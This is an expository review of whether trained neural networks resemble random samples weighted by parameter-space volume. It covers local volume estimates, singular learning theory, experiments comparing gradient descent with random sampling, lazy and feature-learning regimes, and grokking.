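Nobody can sample enough random networks to find a good language model, so researchers estimate volumes near a trained network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the trained weights the anchor, choose a cost that measures how far another network departs from it, and set a cutoff for that cost. The neighbourhood contains every point reachable from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the cutoff. Its local volume is the total probability, or the ordinary volume, of those points.

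For the cost, they mostly use the KL divergence, which measures how much a network's predicted probabilities differ from the anchor's, averaged over a set of inputs. One could use the training loss instead, but two networks with equal loss may behave quite differently. They prefer to measure the size of a neighbourhood with the initialization distribution rather than ordinary volume. Some weights have no effect on behaviour, such as those attached to image pixels that are always blank, and a neighbourhood that extends forever in those directions has infinite ordinary volume. Local volume is then the probability that a randomly initialized network lands in the neighbourhood.

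To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions from the anchor and measure the distance r along each at which the cost reaches the cutoff. In the simplest version, the estimate is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. When n is in the millions, the few directions with the largest r contribute almost all of the volume, and random sampling rarely finds them, so the simple estimate is very likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by using gradient statistics that common optimizers already keep to sample flat directions more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so a larger estimate is usually better, but they don't know how close their best estimates are to the truth.

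For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that a random draw of weights has about a 1 in 10^(360,000,000) chance of landing within 0.01 nats of the trained model. Such a small probability is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which attributes generalization to good solutions taking up a lot of space, because the hypothesis concerns the relative volumes of solutions that fit. Suppose one neighbourhood has a prior probability of 10^(−360,000,000) and another, which fits equally well, has 10^(−360,000,010). Under the posterior, the first is ten billion times as likely as the second, because P(S), the tiny probability that a random network fits at all, divides both and cancels.

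The estimate's absolute size mostly reflects the number of weights. If each of 31 million weights independently had one chance in ten of landing in an acceptable range, the joint probability would already be 1 in 10^31,000,000. The estimate also depends on the cutoff and covers only one neighbourhood, whereas P(f) adds up every region that gives the same function, including the copies we get by reordering neurons. It does rule out guess and check as a way to build a language model. We need gradient descent to explain how training finds a solution, and the volume hypothesis is only about which solution it finds.

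Scherlis and Belrose distinguish versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability of ending at θ depends only on the prior density and the loss there. They think this is probably false for real networks. Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step, samples the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Runs of ordinary gradient descent also don't follow the posterior at small scales. If a bowl-shaped loss curves four times as strongly in one direction as in another, a posterior would be at most twice as wide along the gentle direction. But a round cloud of starting points narrows exponentially in each direction, at a rate set by the curvature. With curvatures of 1 and 4 and very small steps, the cloud is about 20 times as wide along the gentle direction as along the steep one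 after one unit of training time (the learning rate times the number of steps), and about 400 times as wide after two.

They endorse a weaker version, the basin volume hypothesis, in which runs may spread unevenly within a basin but the probability of ending in each basin is proportional to its prior measure. Because they define a basin as the whole region that flows towards a given low-loss region, the claim is true almost by definition for gradient descent without noise: a run that starts in a basin ends at the bottom of it. The open question is whether the low-loss regions that take up the most space also have the largest basins. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) found a close match between the two on small classification tasks by comparing how often training reached a function with that function's posterior probability.

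Scherlis and Belrose tested a different prediction, that networks that generalize badly have smaller neighbourhoods. They trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the usual way, and trained a "poisoned" copy with an extra penalty that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fit the training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse, and the volume of its neighbourhood was smaller at the end of training. That volume had been larger than the ordinary network's for much of training, and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit. This supports the idea that solutions that generalize badly take up less space. It doesn't show that ordinary training avoids them for that reason, since the researchers had to change the loss to reach one.

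### How volume shrinks with the tolerance

Local volume depends on the cutoff, so it helps to know how it changes as the cutoff shrinks. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within c of the loss at a minimum. For small c,

V(c) ~ c^λ

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different parameter settings can give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted his coefficient to the surroundings of a single solution and showed how to estimate it for large networks.

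Two losses with two weights each show what λ measures. For w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below c form a disc with area πc, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero on both axes, and λ = ¼. Making c 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region 10,000-fold and the second only about 10-fold. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss stays flat, which can make λ much smaller. Roughly, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error.

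The exponent has two advantages over a raw volume. If we rescale the weights without changing the function, the volume of a neighbourhood measured in the new units can change, but λ stays the same under any smooth and invertible change of variables. The exponent also determines how the posterior weighs fit against simplicity. Lau and colleagues give the formula for the free energy of the region around a solution, which is lower when the region has more posterior probability:

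F ≈ n · Lₙ + λ · log n

Here n is the number of training examples and Lₙ the average loss on them at the solution. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.00001 lower per example than a simple one, but a λ that is higher by 2. With a million examples, the lower loss counts 10 in favour of the accurate solution and the higher λ counts 2 · ln(1,000,000) ≈ 28 against it, so the posterior favours the simple one. With ten million examples, the figures are 100 and about 32, so the posterior favours the accurate one. This forecast can hold even if no single run switches between them.

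The formula describes the limit of many examples and very small tolerances, but real measurements are made at a finite scale. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that the measurer must choose how large a region around the solution to examine, and that a region's coefficient is the smallest of the coefficients within it. Scherlis and Belrose are interested in the volume itself, over the full range of cutoffs. For Pythia 31M, they found that it shrank at about the rate expected for a loss that curves in every direction, where λ is half the number of weights. At that rate, a cutoff ten times stricter would reduce the probability by a factor of about 10 to the power of 15 million. Estimates of λ from the training loss are lower, and they suspect the difference comes from their use of the KL divergence or of the initialization distribution.

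To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues sample weights near the solution with a noisy form of gradient descent that pulls the samples back towards it, then multiply the average rise in loss by n/log n. They applied this to ResNet18, an image classifier, as it trained on the CIFAR-10 data set. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (the share of each step carried over into the next) all led to a lower estimate of λ and a higher test accuracy, even though most of the runs reached almost zero training loss. P(f|S) doesn't include these settings, because it depends only on the architecture, the initialization distribution and the data. So the posterior alone can't explain why the runs ended in solutions of different complexity, and the explanation has to include how the optimizer moved the weights.

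## Experiments that compare gradient training with random sampling

The optimizer's settings affect which solution a run finds, but the runs on CIFAR-10 don't show how much of a trained network's behaviour those settings account for. To find out, several studies since 2020 have compared networks trained by gradient descent with networks drawn at random from those that fit the same data, with conflicting results.

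### How often SGD finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues reported a close match between two probabilities for the same function f. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, has reached f when it first fits the training set S. P_B(f|S) is the posterior probability of f, which is how often guess and check would produce it.

The researchers identified each function by its answers on 100 test images. In the main experiment, the network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST data set as even or odd, so each function was a string of 100 zeros and ones, one of about 10^30 possible strings. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 images, stopped after the first full pass that left no training errors, and recorded the string. They did this a million times, starting from new random weights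 each time, and counted how often each string came up.

They couldn't estimate P_B in the same way, because practically no random network classifies 10,000 images correctly, so they used a Gaussian process. Each output of a random network is a sum over many neurons, so as the layers get wider, the outputs on any fixed list of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture determines its covariances. A standard formula then gives the distribution of the outputs on the test images, conditional on the correct outputs on the training images. They drew a million samples from this distribution and converted positive outputs to 1 and all others to 0.

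SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average and the Gaussian process 1.61%. The two samples shared 913 strings, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. The same few tens of strings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For these strings, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. That difference is small when the average string has a probability of about 10^(−30), but it would matter for predicting which of two fairly common outcomes to expect. The two methods' probabilities were also strongly correlated for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews.

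The agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. SGD then made errors on 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the SGD runs, so SGD mostly reached functions that the posterior sample did not contain. They suggest that SGD follows the posterior only when some functions have so much more volume than others that other features of the training path matter little. Wrong labels reduce those differences in volume. By contrast, the correlation tightened as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

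Even with correct labels, the optimizer's settings affected test error. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size lowered the error to 2.14%. The posterior doesn't depend on these settings, so it can't match all three results. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. That is fair if the question is why networks generalize at all, but here the larger batch size more than doubled the error.

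These results depend on the Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Earlier work had shown that it approximates the prior of finite networks well. The posterior is harder to check because it conditions on fitting all the training images. A random network is so unlikely to do this that a small error in the prior could become a large error in the posterior. For the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, the calculation also needed a second approximation, and the two probabilities matched less closely.

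### Guess and check on 16 images

Guess and check needs no such approximation, but it quickly becomes too slow as the number of images grows. If each image belongs to one of two classes, random guesses label 16 images correctly once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) compared SGD with methods that don't use gradients. They first showed that bad solutions exist by using SGD with a poisoned loss to fit eleven training examples while failing on five test examples. They then tried guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training examples. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 in LeNet, a small convolutional network, and used pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also tried Pattern Search, which improves a network by trial and error. They reported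 that these methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD when training examples were few, and proposed the volume hypothesis as the explanation.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the result to the starting weights. In a ReLU network like LeNet, multiplying all the weights of one layer by ten multiplies the outputs by ten but doesn't change which class scores highest. Guess and check therefore gives the same results whatever the scale of the random weights. The scale does affect SGD, because the gradient of the loss depends on the size of the outputs. If the correct class leads by m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.27 at m = 1 and 0.000045 at m = 10. Weights between −1 and 1 give large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly,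 the gradient is close to zero and SGD nearly stops.

Peleg and Hein used each method to collect 2,000 networks that classified 16 images of zeros and sevens without error. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. Kaiming initialization, the usual choice in practice, scales the random weights to suit the size of each layer. It raised SGD's accuracy to 96.3% but did not improve guess and check.

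They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were about as good as those trained from ordinary random starts. SGD was therefore still moving through the set of networks that fit the training images, towards those that classify the images by a wider margin.

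Part of the dispute is about what counts as fitting the data. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training as soon as the network made no errors, whereas Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data and reached a much lower loss. A defender of the volume hypothesis could ask for a comparison with random networks whose loss is equally low. Chiang and colleagues had already made such a comparison by grouping networks with similar loss, but the result depends on how one measures the loss.

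Scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any classification, so researchers must first divide the outputs by some measure of scale. Chiang and colleagues used the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). This overstates the scale of wide layers. A 4 × 4 identity matrix has a Frobenius norm of 2 and a 100 × 100 identity matrix has one of 10, though neither changes the length of any input. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the fastest rate at which the output changes with the input, estimated on the training and test images. The normalized output roughly measures how far an image is from the boundary between the classes.

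The choice of measure reversed one finding. Among networks of similar loss, guess and check improved with width on the first measure and got worse on the second. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average accuracy over all the networks that fit, which requires no such choice. By that average, width helped SGD and made little difference to guess and check, while depth made guess and check worse and SGD either worse or no better. They also tested SGD after a single pass through the data, when its networks had about the same range of losses as the random ones. SGD was still more accurate on average within each group of similar loss, so lower loss can't fully explain its advantage.

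These results hold for two classes at a time and at most 32 training images. Peleg and Hein could not test whether random sampling catches up with more training images.

### Counting networks by their accuracy

Experiments on larger data sets seemed to show the opposite. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a study that Yang and colleagues published the same year in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. They used techniques from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms, to estimate how much of parameter space lies at each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, the volume at low training loss was largest where test performance was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. They called this a "high-entropy advantage". In one example it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

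Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, and tested networks on 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. The probability of labeling even 30 images correctly by random guessing is 10^(−30), which rules out guess and check, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001 to count how many states of a physical system have each energy.

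To have something to count, Pakman and colleagues allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1. Their base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, so there were 2^75,958 possible networks. Let A be the number of training images that a network classifies correctly, Q its test accuracy, and g(A, Q) the number of networks with that combination. The algorithm begins with the same guess for every g(A, Q) and a random network, and then repeats four steps:

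1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine.
2. Measure the new network's accuracies, A′ and Q′, on all the training and test images.
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718.

If one combination contains a million times as many networks as another, an ordinary random walk would visit it about a million times as often. In this method, every visit raises the estimate for that combination, which makes a return less likely, and the visits even out only when the two estimates differ by a factor of about a million. Whenever the visits are roughly even, the computer replaces f with its square root, which makes the corrections finer, and starts counting visits again. Pakman and colleagues stopped after 17 such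 reductions. They ran four or six walks in parallel, each restricted to its own range of accuracies, and let walks with overlapping ranges swap networks. The longest computation took 645 hours.

The resulting curve shows how many of the networks with no training errors have each test accuracy. It falls so steeply on both sides of its peak that a randomly drawn network would almost certainly have an accuracy close to the peak, which Pakman and colleagues therefore took as the accuracy of random sampling. For comparison, they trained the same binary networks with full-batch gradient descent (GD), which uses all the examples at every step, and with SGD on mini-batches.

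On MNIST, the base network trained with 30, 300 and 600 images reached 28.5%, 66.6% and 75.0% with random sampling, and 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5% with gradient descent. The table shows each training method's lead over random sampling in percentage points. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, the wider one has twice as many neurons in its hidden fully connected layer, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

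| Data and network | GD, 30 images | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
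| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Random sampling does worse than gradient training in every row, by at least five points. Full-batch gradient descent's lead shrinks steadily with more data, except for the deeper network on MNIST, where it grows again between 300 and 600 images. SGD's lead grows over that interval in three of the six rows, but by at most 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between SGD runs.

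Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more images also depends on the measure. With the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent at 30 images, 2.0 times as many at 300 and 2.2 times as many at 600. The gap in percentage points still narrowed because both methods made fewer errors. With the base network on Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

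Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They also found that the peak narrowed with more data, meaning that typical solutions had more similar test accuracy. Mingard and colleagues' near-tie at 10,000 images fits this trend, but they used a two-class task, much wider networks and an approximate posterior. It is also unclear how far the trend extends to ordinary networks, whose weights can take any value. The largest network that Pakman and colleagues studied had 151,862 weights, and they say they wanted to isolate geometric effects, not model modern large-scale training.

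### Large regions and numerous regions

Peleg and Hein concluded that, among networks that fit a few images, those that generalize well fill only a small part of the volume. This seems to conflict with Scherlis and Belrose's finding that the poisoned image classifier had a smaller neighbourhood than the ordinary one. They also found this difference when they used clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

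The findings are compatible, because Scherlis and Belrose compared individual neighbourhoods, while guess and check samples from all of them together. Suppose the region around a good solution is 1,000 times as large as the region around any bad one, but a million bad regions also fit the data. A random draw from these regions then lands in the good one about 0.1% of the time. If more training data leave only 100 bad regions, it lands there about 91% of the time. Nobody has counted the regions, but this may be why random sampling improves so much between 30 and 600 images.

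Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, to learn how often SGD would find each region. They have not yet done this.

### What theory says about width and depth

Mathematicians can compare the two methods exactly in models simple enough to analyse. Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorization, in which the weights form several matrices whose product must reproduce an unknown matrix from a few measurements. The unknown matrix has low rank, meaning that a few of its rows determine the rest. Suppose the first row of a 2 × 2 matrix is (1, 2) and the second is (2, ?). If the matrix has rank one, the second row must be twice the first, so the missing entry is 4.

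Guess and check does badly here when the layers are wide. Each entry in the product of two very wide random weight matrices is a sum of many independent terms, so the four entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Keeping only the products that match the three known entries therefore gives no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks with no activation and for activations that satisfy σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh. As width grows, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Earlier work proved that gradient descent generalizes well in this kind of problem. Alexander and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this is the first canonical case in which guess and check is provably inferior to gradient descent.

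Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so the products that match the three known entries tend to have a fourth entry near 4. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check becomes perfect as depth grows, for networks without activation functions whose weights are scaled to keep the size of the product fixed. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

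Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give the volume hypothesis firmer support in ReLU networks. They consider a network drawn uniformly from all the weight settings, within fixed limits, that fit n training examples. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d closely matches the true function, and that the network we draw has width W and depth D. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the drawn network is wrong on a new input with probability at most about

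wdWD/n

With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about ten million weights. Random sampling can therefore generalize from far fewer examples than there are weights. The proof works because a great many weight settings make the large network reproduce the small one. With enough examples, these settings take up much more volume than the ones that fit the data but generalize badly.

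This doesn't contradict the result on wide factorizations, since ReLU does not satisfy σ(−x) = −σ(x). The bound grows with W, so for a fixed number of examples it eventually becomes useless as the network widens. It limits the error of random sampling but doesn't show that random sampling does as well as gradient descent.

### Large language models

These results are hard to extrapolate to language models, which have far more weights and far more training data than the networks in these experiments. More data usually narrowed the gap between gradient descent and random sampling, but wider networks increased it in Peleg and Hein's tests. We don't know which effect would be stronger at the scale of a language model.

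It is also unclear what would count as a random solution for a language model. In the image experiments, a solution is a network with no training errors. A language model can't predict every next word, because the preceding text often allows several, so researchers would have to choose a level of loss at which a network counts as fitting. The estimate for Pythia 31M gives the volume around one trained model and doesn't compare it with other models that predict text equally well. Researchers can sample at random around the weights of a pretrained model, but gradient descent found those weights.

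Finally, the test images were of the same kind as the training images. Networks that give the same answers on 100 such images may still differ in unfamiliar situations, so the agreement Mingard and colleagues found doesn't show that SGD and random sampling would give a language model the same goals.

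## How far training moves a network from its starting point

In the linear examples, many training runs gave the same spread of models as conditioning on the data. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, but a smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance. A network should therefore behave much like those examples if its weights barely move during training, but it may not if they move far.

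### Lazy training and the tangent kernel

Let θ₀ be the starting weights. While θ stays close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output on input x would change with each weight at the start. The right side is linear in the weights, though usually not in x. In lazy training, this approximation holds until training ends. The entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) then act as fixed features of the input, and training only changes how the network combines them.

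A gradient step on one example also changes the outputs on other inputs. With squared error, a small step on the example (x′, y′) changes the output on x in proportion to the error on x′ and to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ)

This function is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. If K stays constant and we train on the single example until the network fits it, the final output on any input x is

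f₀(x) + (K(x, x′)/K(x′, x′)) · (y′ − f₀(x′))

where f₀ is the function the network computed at the start. In the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, K(x, x′) is just x·x′. The run that started from (3, 0) gave 3 on both the training input (1, 2) and the unseen input (1, 0). Training raised the first output by 2, so it raised the second by 2 · 1/5, to the 3.4 found earlier. With many examples, a matrix of kernel values replaces the ratio.

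Jacot and colleagues proved that a network with very wide layers behaves this way throughout training, under a particular scaling of its weights. As the width grows, K at initialization approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation and the spread of the starting weights, and K stays constant during training. With squared error, the training errors then split into components that shrink independently, each at its own constant rate.

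### How scale produces the lazy regime

Narrow networks can behave this way too. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α. With α = 1,000, the weights need to move only about a thousandth as far to produce the same change in output. The error in the linear approximation grows with the square of that distance, so it falls to about a millionth of its former size before the output is multiplied by 1,000, and to about a thousandth after. In networks with activations like ReLU and no bias terms, larger starting weights have the same effect, as long as the initial output stays small.

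Width produces lazy training through the same arithmetic. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of n neurons, and its output is the sum of their contributions divided by √n. If n = 10,000 and all the contributions change in the same direction, each has to change by only 0.01 to raise the output by 1. If we divide by n instead, each has to change by 1, so the neurons' responses to inputs must change substantially however wide the network is. Training that changes these responses substantially is called feature learning.

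*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) analyzes a family of scalings for deep networks, which set how each layer's multiplier, its starting weights and the learning rate vary with width. Yang and Hu proved that every scaling under which training is stable and changes the network's output leads, at infinite width, either to feature learning or to training with a fixed kernel, but not both. The default settings of common software lead to the fixed kernel, because the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable. Yang and Hu proposed an alternative, the maximal update parametrization or μP, which rescales the first and last layers so that every layer learns as much as it can without making training unstable.

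Yang and Hu compared the two limits on Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the text around it. In the fixed-kernel limit, the representations of US cities and states stayed essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit the cities separated from the states. These results are for infinitely wide networks, and Yang and Hu note that networks of ordinary width do learn features under the default settings.

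Whether lazy networks learn features depends partly on how one defines feature learning. Jacot and colleagues noted that each hidden neuron changes less as its layer widens, but that the neurons' combined change still affects the output. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that features evolve in ReLU networks trained on text in the lazy regime.

### The same data and model with different starting scales

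In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) used a small model to study how the regime affects the solution. The model is a linear predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … in which each coefficient is a difference of squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Training changes the u's and v's, which all start at the same value α, so the predictor starts at zero for every α.

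We can train this model on the single example used before, x = (1, 2) with answer y = 5, using steps so small that the weights move continuously (gradient flow). The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so each uᵢ grows exponentially while the output is too low, and each vᵢ shrinks exponentially. At any moment,

uᵢ = α·e^(k·xᵢ/2) and vᵢ = α·e^(−k·xᵢ/2)

where k grows from zero as training proceeds. Subtracting the squares gives

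wᵢ = 2α² sinh(k·xᵢ)

with sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. Training stops when w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and this condition fixes k.

For α = 10, k is only 0.005. At such small values sinh(z) is almost equal to z, so w is proportional to x and the solution is (1, 2), the same one that ordinary linear regression reached from zero. Training moves u₂ only from 10 to 10.05. For α = 0.01, k has to reach about 5.06, where sinh grows exponentially. The second coefficient becomes much larger than the first, and u₂ ends at 158 times its starting value.

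| Starting value α | w₁ (also the prediction for the unseen input (1, 0)) | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 |

All four solutions fit the example exactly. The kernel, which shows what changed inside the model, gives both inputs the same weight at the start. Training barely changes it for α = 10, but for α = 0.01 it ends up giving the second input about 158 times as much weight as the first.

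Woodworth and colleagues proved that, whenever gradient flow fits the data in this model, it reaches the fitting solution with the smallest value of

Q(w) = α² · Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

For large α, Q is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, and (1, 2) is the point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 where that sum is smallest. As α approaches zero, Q becomes proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which is smallest at (0, 2.5). Minimizing the sum of absolute values helps when only a few inputs matter. If 5 inputs out of 1,000 affect the answer, training from a very small start needs on the order of 5 · ln(1,000) ≈ 35 examples, leaving out constants, while training from a large start needs on the order of 1,000.

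How far training moves a network also depends on how the starting weights are balanced between layers, not only on their overall size. In a similar model, *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that a strong imbalance between the two layers' starting weights pushes training towards the lazy regime.

### Measurements on real networks

If real networks were lazy, replacing them with their linear approximations would barely reduce their accuracy. Chizat and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with widened versions of two image classifiers. VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with standard training and 61.7% when linearized, and ResNet fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. Some of the gap comes from optimization, because the linearized networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on the training images. A linearized network that other researchers had designed to avoid this problem reached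 77.4% test accuracy, still well below standard training.

Woodworth and colleagues varied the starting scale of a network with 5,000 hidden neurons and trained it on the MNIST digits until it made no training errors. The test error was about 1.4% at up to twice the usual scale and about 2.4% at 50 times that scale or more. Guess and check gives the same results at any starting scale, so it can't match both error rates. In this and their other experiments, the standard initialization was just outside the lazy regime.

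In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues tested when a network's kernel moves away from its initial state. They trained an image classifier normally for some number of epochs (passes through the data), then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and finished training. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of switching at the start, and switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs matched normal training. The kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs, then more slowly at a steady rate. Very small learning rates did not close the gap between early switching and normal training, so large steps alone can't explain why the linear approximation did worse.

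Fort and colleagues also copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on different random mini-batches. Copies made during the first two or three epochs ended in different low-loss regions, while copies made later ended in the same one. The random order of the data therefore had its largest effect early in training, when the kernel was changing fastest.

The most direct evidence on language models comes from *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), which trained models of 124 million to 4.5 billion weights on web text with six different optimizers. In the 124-million-weight models, both the weights and the hidden activations were far from their initial values after 5,000 steps, so training was not lazy. Models trained with different optimizers also grew less alike internally during training.

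Yet the models agreed closely on which text was hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues compared two models' losses on each batch of held-out text. After 10,000 steps, the losses of models trained with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimizer, differed by a nearly constant 0.07. A score for how well the loss patterns matched, where 1 is a perfect match, rose above 0.95 after about 2,000 steps for all the optimizers. Models that started from independent random weights disagreed at first but reached similar agreement in about as many steps.

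Training one of the two models on academic papers or source code instead of web text kept the score below 0.95 throughout, even with the same optimizer. This doesn't distinguish selection from steering, because changing the data also changes which networks fit. Agreement on average losses is also weaker than agreement on behaviour, since some passages are hard for almost any model. The agreement on losses weakened on text unlike the training data and did not clearly appear on random strings of words. Still, the result shows that networks can move far from different starting points and arrive at similar patterns of success and failure.

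### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but only much later starts doing well on new examples. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the first prominent examples came from small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Researchers have since found grokking in other tasks, including image classification.

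Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, use the two regimes to explain the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. At first the network fits the training examples with its initial features, as a fixed-kernel method would, and those features generalize badly. The features keep changing slowly after the training loss is low, and eventually the network finds a solution that generalizes. They demonstrated this with a two-layer network that learned a polynomial. The delay depended on the scale of the output, which sets how fast features change, and on how well the initial features suited the task. They also report evidence from MNIST and one-layer transformers.

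*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) disputes the claim that training begins with a lazy stage. In its experiments, the network's internal representations changed before test performance improved, which agrees with earlier measurements of the kernel by Zheng and colleagues. So the delay in test performance may occur without a frozen kernel, as long as the features improve more slowly than the fit to the training data.

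*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) keeps the two stages but relates them to volume by comparing the local learning coefficients of the solutions reached in each. On this account, the relative posterior probability of different regions helps explain where the network ends up. But the posterior doesn't depend on training time, so it can't be used to predict how long a run will remain at a solution that memorizes the training data and fails on new examples.

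### Why small movement does not favour steering

Small movement from the starting point is weak evidence for steering, even though the final network looks like an adjusted version of the initial one. The path of training matters least in the lazy regime, where the weights move little. Each update there is a combination of the vectors ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), one for each training example, and these vectors stay fixed. Among the points the run can reach by adding such combinations to its starting weights, only one fits all the examples. Plain gradient descent that fits the data therefore ends at that point, whatever the order of the examples, the batch size or the learning rate.

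Random restarts also behave much like posterior sampling. A very wide network starts as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution over functions, and lazy training with squared error applies the same linear correction rule to every draw, so the trained functions are Gaussian too. As He and colleagues explained, the distribution of trained functions is generally not exactly the posterior, but we can calculate both from kernels known before training.

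The solution a single lazy run reaches still depends on its starting point. In the squared-weights model with α = 10, starting u₁ and v₁ at 2α instead of α changes the solution from (1, 2) to about (2.5, 1.25), because the larger weights respond more strongly. With α = 0.01, the same change moves the solution only from (0.016, 2.49) to (0.06, 2.47). Woodworth and colleagues proved that the relative sizes of the starting weights affect the solution in the lazy limit but not in the limit of very small starts. So the solution depends less on these relative sizes when training changes the weights many times over than when it moves them little in proportion to their starting values.

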